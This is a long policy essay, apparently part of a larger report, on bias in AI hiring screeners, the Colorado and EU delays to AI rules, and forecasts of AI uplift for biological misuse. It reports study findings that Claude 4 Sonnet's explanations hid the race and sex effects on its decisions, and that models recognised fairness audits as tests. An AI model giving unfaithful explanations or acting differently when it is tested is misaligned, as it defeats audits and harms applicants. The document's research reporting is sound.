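In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt included details about Meta. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black or female applicants.

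The gaps were hard to predict. When the three models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the names did not solve the problem, since some models inferred race from a college with mostly Black students. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who relied on those explanations would have found nothing wrong.

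Changing the model's internal calculations reduced bias more reliably. The researchers found the pattern of activity that distinguished Black from White or male from female applicants, and shifted it to the midpoint between the two groups. This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in four open models, but lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't make this change, so the developer would have to.

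The most recent audits found smaller gaps. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after correction for multiple tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a smaller study of four models and 210 résumés, found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. These results are encouraging, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, so they did not repeat the conditions that produced the largest gaps a year earlier.

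The result also depends on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five was from DeepSeek, whose V3.1 model favored women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test. An employer's system could therefore favor women for interviews but suggest lower salaries for them.

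Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect in some cases, accounting for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest reflects how people tend to describe men and women, so a model that ignored names would still produce that part of the gap.

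### Models that prefer their own writing

Progress may also create new kinds of unfairness. Many applicants now write their résumés with AI, and employers may use the same model to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models then judged the résumés, most preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The preference was particularly strong in larger models such as GPT-4o.

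In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own, which gives the second group an impact ratio of 0.63 to 0.81. Discrimination law does not protect people who write their own résumés as a group, but the preference could put older or poorer applicants at a disadvantage if they use AI less.

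Xu and colleagues reduced the models' preference for their own writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling them to ignore who had written a résumé or by combining their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own writing. An audit that only swapped names would have missed this preference, because both résumés in each pair would have had the same style.

### Whether human review corrects the bias

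Only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). To find out how much protection human review offers against bias, the researchers gave 528 people a series of hiring tasks. In each, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White and two non-White candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

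Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI advice, but their choices changed when they saw recommendations from a simulated AI. For high-status jobs, they favored White candidates 75% of the time when about 74% of the recommendations did, and 90% of the time when all of them did. They favored non-White candidates just as strongly when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it.

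The setup probably exaggerates the effect. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and few of them had much hiring experience. A recruiter who sees a biased system reject an obviously better candidate might overrule it. But real recruiters have little time and many similar applicants, so a law that relies on human review should require evidence that reviewers overrule bad recommendations.

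Better models will not necessarily persuade people more. An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), found that some accurate models did not make people more likely to follow their advice. Better models could therefore change both how biased the advice is and how much people rely on it, and an audit of the model alone measures only the bias.

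### How a fairer model can harm more people

Progress in AI can affect fairness by changing the bias in each decision, the number of decisions employers hand to AI, and how many employers share the same model. The audits above measure only the bias in each decision.

Suppose an older AI tool screens 1 million applications from a disadvantaged group and selects them 2 percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants from other groups. A newer tool has a gap of 0.5 points, but employers use it for 10 million applications from the same group because it is better and cheaper.

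| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from the disadvantaged group | 1 million | 10 million |
| Gap in selection rate | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Selections lost to bias | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The gap falls by three-quarters, but the AI's bias leads to two and a half times as many lost selections. Whether applicants are worse off overall depends on how people used to screen the other 9 million applications. If they screened with a gap of 2.1 points, the figure Keita and colleagues cite from a large experiment with American employers, human bias led to another 189,000 lost selections, and the total falls from 209,000 to 50,000. If they treated the groups equally, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did without AI, the total rises from 20,000 to 50,000. The total stays the same if the human gap was about a third of a percentage point.

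When employers share a screening model, applicants rejected by one are more likely to be rejected by the others. Suppose screeners reject 50% of group A and 52% of group B, and everyone applies to ten employers. If the employers decide independently, about 0.10% of group A and 0.14% of group B are rejected by all ten, a difference of less than 0.05 percentage points. If all ten use the same model with the same criteria, they reject the same people each time, so 50% of group A and 52% of group B are rejected everywhere. That 2-point difference is more than 40 times as large as the difference under independent decisions. Even if a better model halved it, it would still be about 20 times as large as under independent decisions.

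More accurate models could also encourage firms to use the same one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyzes a market in which each firm chooses between a shared ranking of applicants and a less accurate private one. A firm that considers only accuracy will choose the shared ranking, although applicants may benefit when several firms assess them independently.

### Evidence from 4 million real applications

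Real employers rarely all use the same model, but many buy from the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants had played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose algorithms then recommended some of the applicants. The algorithms were not large language models, but the data show how deployed screening systems affected real people.

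Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each job separately, about 11% of jobs showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the algorithms had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most favored group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model, so an average across employers can hide adverse impact even from a company that looks for it.

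These figures are limited because only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' abilities. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, not proof that it broke the law.

Rejections tended to fall on the same people. Of those who applied to four jobs, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten jobs, 4% were rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering in a comparison experiment that had sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. But those résumés were designed to be equally appealing, and real applicants vary in ability, so some of the clustering among real applicants may reflect weak candidates whom any careful screener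 would reject.

The researchers tested this partly by running 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would need to apply to about 25 jobs, rather than the 10 needed if decisions were independent, to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may provide evidence about newer systems. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law,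 according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject broader class claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. It also points out that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027.

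No court has found that Workday's software discriminated, so the case is not yet evidence that it did, but it shows how hard such evidence is to get. More than three years after Mobley sued, the two sides still disagree about whether the software scored these applicants at all. They also disagree about whether employers who buy from the same vendor effectively share a screening system. If Workday's customers set up the features very differently, there is less danger that they will all reject the same applicants, but an audit of one customer would reveal little about the rest.

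### What forecasts of capability can say about fairness

Most of the audits vary race and sex through names, but the largest group of plaintiffs in the Mobley lawsuit is suing over age. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments with human employers, which found that discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. Better results on name-based tests are therefore weak evidence about age or disability bias.

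A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested identified undisguised audits as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time without prompting. They gave tied rankings to candidates who differed only in race, but also to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. In disguised tests, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic trait did. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt and ranking method it uses, and vary the order of the candidates.

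Forecasts that models will complete longer tasks are of little help in predicting bias per decision. The direction of the racial gap changed between model generations, and Karvonen and Marks changed its size just by adding a company description. Such forecasts are more useful for estimating how many hiring tasks employers could hand over to AI, though not how many they will. Whether employers will use the same models depends mainly on the market for hiring software.

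Colorado and the EU have postponed rules on such systems. A government that wants to act now can require employers to keep selection rates for each job and to repeat their audits whenever they change the model, the prompt or the hiring criteria. It would also need records from vendors, because no single employer can see whether the same applicants are being rejected everywhere else.

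## Colorado and the EU postpone rules against discrimination by AI

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law before any company had to comply. A month later the European Parliament voted to delay the AI Act's rules on hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months. Employers and lenders were already using such software, so the delay left anyone it treated unfairly without the protection of the new rules.

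### The law that Colorado never applied

Senate Bill 24-205 covered *consequential decisions*, which affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care or similar goods. It required developers of AI systems and the companies using them, called deployers, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it met its duties to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, review each system every year for discrimination, and report any it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

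Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations". His administration had wanted a task force instead, and he asked legislators to align the law with evidence-based recommendations if Congress did not act, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards.

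Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's law, said AI systems were "evolving faster than we can write and pass policy on them". He was arguing for legislation, though others cite the same speed as a reason to wait. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* also quotes Workday, the software company that Derek Mobley had sued a year earlier, calling the law "a critical first step".

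### Two years of negotiation

Within a month of the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to narrow the law. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from companies such as Google and Amazon and from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much people disagreed about them. Changes to the duty of care and to an exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees were among the hardest to agree on. The report contains no new measurements of bias.

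Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025 either. At a special session that August, they moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give themselves another regular session to negotiate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. Cost was a major reason for the delay. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that the state's budget director expected the law to cost the state alone $2.5 million to $5 million a year, while Polis gave a figure of up to $6 million.

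The state learned more about the law's scope during this time. In 2024 its budget analysts had set aside no money for compliance because the law did not clearly apply to any existing state computer system, most of which followed rules that people had programmed. Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) reports that by September 2025 suppliers had added generative AI to many products that agencies already used, and that the agencies disagreed about which ones the law covered. The court system concluded that the law covered the software that gives people on probation a risk score. It asked for seven staff to handle the work and was given half a position.

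A second task force, convened by Polis, then spent about six months on a new framework. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* credits the task force with many of the ideas in Senate Bill 26-189. The bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, compared with 28 to 7 and 41 to 22 for the 2024 law. Almost everyone in the legislature could support the new law, mostly because the negotiations had removed the duties that businesses disliked.

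### What the new law dropped and kept

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly review for discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
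| Notice that software is involved | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Required, except for opinions, predictions and scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

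The new duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it is known to fail. Both must keep records for three years. Until 2030, a company that breaks the rules usually gets 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can sue, but it can lose that protection if it breaks them knowingly or repeatedly.

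The replacement is stronger in some ways. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, meaningful human review requires a trained person who can overrule the system, looks at the primary evidence and does not simply accept the software's output. This addresses Wilson and colleagues' finding that people followed biased hiring recommendations, but only for rejected applicants who ask for a review. The law also voids contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other, and requires courts to divide fault between them. This could matter in disputes like Mobley's, in which Workday argues that its customers made the decisions.

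But the legislature removed the duties most likely to reveal bias. The hypothetical program from the discussion of hiring tests recommended 120 of 200 applicants from one group and 90 of 200 from another. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for such a disparity every year. All 190 rejected applicants can get an explanation under the new law, but the explanations don't have to include the groups' selection rates. The employer doesn't have to calculate those rates either, because it only has to keep records showing that it complied with the law. From 2028 the attorney general will report each year on lawsuits filed and grace periods offered, but these reports won't show how common discrimination is.

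Colorado repealed the requirement for impact assessments before anyone had completed one under the law, so it never found out whether they were useful or what they cost. A defender of the change could say, perhaps rightly, that discrimination was already illegal and that the assessments might have become mere paperwork.

### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims, one of which is that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI also argued that key provisions were too vague and that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders.

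The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected groups, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The second objection was stronger, because the exemption made the protection uneven. Otherwise, the law's definition of discrimination covered unlawful treatment that disfavored anyone because of race or other listed traits, so it could have protected White and male applicants from the newer models that favored Black or female applicants in several audits.

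Polis's second task force had started work months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit alone cannot explain the rewrite, but it may still keep the new law from having much effect. On April 27 the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the 2024 law, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the case (Legislative Council Staff, *SB 26-189*, 2026). Enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so if the order still stands on January 1, companies will have obligations that nobody can enforce. In July, a Trump administration proposal still cited the repealed law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

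### The attorney general's draft rules

Weiser published interim draft rules on October 6. The most important one concerns when software "materially influences" a decision, because the new law applies only in those cases. The draft presumes influence when the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

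The US Chamber of Commerce replied that this confuses correlation with causation (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Agreement between a recruiter and a program is indeed weak evidence that the program influenced the recruiter. If each makes the right yes-or-no decision 80% of the time, they will agree 68% of the time even if neither influences the other. But the employer can find out how the recruiter reached the decision and a rejected applicant cannot, so it is reasonable to make the employer prove that the software did not affect it.

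The Chamber also opposed draft rules that would make deployers name every source of personal data and show people their scores. It asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Colorado had spent two years reducing the burden on businesses, but according to Crenshaw, the department had not published any quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost them.

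### The EU's 16-month delay

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable of the AI Act. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on June 29.

| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
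| AI used in hiring, credit, education and similar areas | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on tools for making intimate images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The European Parliament said the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Companies were waiting for *harmonised standards*, technical documents that spell out how to meet the Act's requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's October 2026 timeline lists only one standard published since the amendment, on quality management,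 and the rest as still in development.

Without standards, a small software vendor would have had to guess what the law's general language required, and could have been fined for guessing wrong. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) found that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, were glad to have the extra time.

However, missing standards do not fully explain why the EU postponed its rules for hiring but not those for general-purpose models. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission has not requested any. Instead, it refers their developers to the Code of Practice, and it could have arranged a similar code for hiring software. That would have been harder, because a few dozen companies develop the largest models while far more sell or use hiring tools. But even an imperfect code would have let the rules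 take effect.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, criticized the amendment for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Someone who wanted stronger protection could make much the same complaint, because job applicants have to wait longer for duties on hiring software that are mostly the same as those legislators wrote in 2024.

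The EU amendment gives companies a clearer legal basis for using sensitive personal data to test their systems, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *歐盟人工智能法案關鍵時程延宕 歐洲議會投票通過修正案*. This could help people find bias, because an employer cannot compare selection rates by race or disability without knowing which applicants belong to which group. Missing data on race also limited the study of pymetrics' algorithms.

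### What the delays bought

A government can delay a rule to gain evidence, to cut costs, or to prepare people to comply. Delaying to gain evidence makes sense only if someone plans to collect it and the result could change the rule. Polis had asked for evidence-based recommendations, but Colorado's first task force collected opinions, and the state postponed its rules in 2025 mainly because of cost and negotiation. The EU postponed its rules to allow more time for preparation. Neither government justified its delay by doubting that AI systems could discriminate.

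Much of the new evidence came from researchers outside government, who published several studies of hiring software while Colorado negotiated. Their findings could have helped legislators write a better law. For instance, the pymetrics study was a reason to require selection rates for each job, but SB 26-189 does not require them.

A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the rule work better. Suppose the EU's rules would have prevented a constant amount of discrimination each month for ten years. A 16-month delay leaves 104 of those 120 months, so the rules have to prevent about 15% more each month to make up for it. If AI changes so fast that the rules are useful for only five years, 44 of 60 months remain, and they have to prevent about 36% more. Fast progress therefore means that a delay has to improve a rule against a present harm by more, because the rule has less time to make up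 for a late start.

The European standards might achieve an improvement of that size if companies would otherwise have complied badly. The case for Colorado's delay is weaker, because the state gained clearer definitions and better liability rules but gave up the general duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly check for it. Colorado could have limited the cost of the duty by applying it first to state agencies or the largest employers. Even one year of assessments from the probation system would have given legislators some evidence about what the duty cost and whether it uncovered bias.

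### Do future risks crowd out present ones?

Some critics of AI safety research argue that talk of future catastrophes distracts people from harms such as discrimination. The EU's timetable seems to fit this claim, since the EU went ahead with duties aimed at the most powerful models but postponed protections for job applicants. The *International AI Safety Report* seems to fit it too. Its 2026 edition narrowed its scope to frontier risks and left out bias, so a minister who relied on that edition alone would learn little about discrimination.

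But alongside future harms, the report still covers scams and other misuse that already hurts people. The gap in its coverage would matter less if governments had an equally prominent report on harms from ordinary systems.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

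This is good evidence that a frightening headline does not make people worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can worry about every problem at once, while legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Years of news coverage might also have effects that a few headlines do not.

The history of the two laws provides some of the missing evidence, and it doesn't support the claim well either. In Colorado, the arguments for narrowing the law were about cost, innovation and differences between state rules, not catastrophic risk. In Europe, the same amendment that postponed the hiring rules also banned tools for making intimate images of real people, a present harm that mostly affects women. Lawmakers narrowed or postponed protections against discrimination mainly because of concerns about compliance. People who want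 stronger rules on hiring software would probably achieve more by producing evidence on what those rules cost than by persuading safety researchers to talk less about the future.

### Rules for outcomes and rules for technologies

An outcome rule forbids a result, such as rejecting applicants because of their age, whatever tool an employer uses. A technology rule creates duties for anyone who uses a particular kind of tool. Colorado's 2024 law combined the two, because it targeted discrimination but applied only to certain AI systems. In *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the law's focus on technology.

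Colorado's experience supports part of that objection. State agencies came under the law, or thought they might, because suppliers had updated products the agencies already owned. Deployers also had to repeat their impact assessments within 90 days of a modification, according to HR Dive. If a vendor substantially modified its model every two months, a customer could still be working on one assessment when the next modification arrived.

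The 2026 law depends less on the kind of software. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, if the output matters to the result. Both an old scoring formula and a language model can qualify. California's rules, which also start on January 1, 2027, apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). An employer there may be able to avoid them by having a qualified person review each recommendation and make the final decision. Colorado's rules would still apply if the recommendation affected the outcome.

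Even so, the new Colorado law has exceptions that may work less well as AI improves. It generally exempts systems that only summarize information for a person to review, without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. Wording alone can carry bias, as Keita and colleagues' salary test showed, though the exemption probably seemed harmless when summaries were simple. A program that described men and women differently in its summaries could bias a recruiter without ranking anyone, and the employer could argue that the law did not apply.

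Outcome rules avoid this problem. Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act applies whether an employer uses a spreadsheet, a language model or no software at all, and under SB 26-189, using automated technology is no defense. But violations are hard to prove, as Mobley's long dispute with Workday under similar laws shows.

Outcome rules are therefore likely to hold up better when AI changes fast, but they need a reliable source of evidence. For example, a legislature could require every large employer to record whom it rejected and at what stage, whether or not it used AI. Investigators could then look for discrimination without first proving that an algorithm had materially influenced a decision. The requirement would burden employers that use no AI, but their records would also show whether their decisions are any fairer than the software's.

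## Biological misuse: expert forecasts against a laboratory trial

An AI model that can coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work helps biology students, but it could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Investigators can look for discrimination in employers' records after it has happened, whereas governments want to act before an AI-assisted epidemic occurs. Policy on biological misuse therefore relies on forecasts and experiments.

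One forecast of AI's abilities in biology proved too low and another too high. Most experts thought models would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025. A few months later, forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success in a laboratory trial, but the trial found no such effect. Developers added safeguards after the virology test result and before the trial result.

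### An ability that arrived years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*. That would raise expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most experts thought AI would reach this and other risky abilities between 2030 and 2040.

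SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists contributed more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio discarded any that a non-expert could answer with a web search, which left 322. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median virologist. xAI has since reported 61% for its Grok 4.1 Thinking model, according to LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*.

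These scores don't mean that o3 is a better virologist than 94% of virologists. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on, and SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contains the shared views of the whole field, while each virologist knows only part of it. When SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model this good would make them more productive, almost all said yes, though none of them was using one.

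If the experts' conditional forecast was sound, o3's score should have raised estimates of the risk about fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a second survey by the same institute, which began after the score came out. Its 77 participants still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose. But someone who expects a score in the 2030s but is asked to imagine it in early 2026 may picture a model far more capable in every way than o3 turned out to be. A law that takes effect at a given test score has the same weakness, because a model may reach the score without the other abilities the law's drafters had in mind.

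In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their best models closed and protected them against misuse, and major economies made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. The reduction is for all the measures together, so a company that only adds filters to its chatbot can't assume it would achieve the same reduction.

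### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. It measured *uplift*, which is how much access to an AI model increases a person's success at a task. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

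Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work out how to do five tasks without technical instruction. The three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Active Site used a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped pay for the trial, but Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before it began.

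Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table shows these results alongside the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

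Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists' predicted success rates were the furthest off, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closer to the trial's result. Their main mistake was overestimating beginners, perhaps because routine laboratory work seems easy to people who do it every day. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

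The results lowered estimates of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Small revisions make sense because the survey also counted laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which a trial of beginners does not cover. The revisions were also much smaller than the original disagreement between forecasters. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

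### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people succeeded in total, so the comparison between the groups is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

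The trial rules out the success rates that most forecasters expected. If the true rate with AI were 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes in about one trial in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in about one trial in 280. But the trial can't rule out the relative uplift they expected, because the confidence interval includes a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they found in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

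The individual tasks provide better evidence, because more people completed some of them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA and somewhat better at the other three tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. AI most likely helped a little, and the lack of a significant difference in the main result does not show that it gave no help.

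### Why AI helped more on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far more uplift when beginners worked only on a computer. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts attempted. The sample was small, and only ten people answered most of the written questions, but the interval is well above 1.

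Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that answering a question is only the start of an experiment. Suppose a project needs a correct plan and then skilled lab work, and 60% of people with only the internet eventually find a correct plan. Even perfect advice on the plan can then raise overall success by at most a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Eight weeks with search engines and videos gave the internet group time to catch up on planning. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar experience among working scientists.

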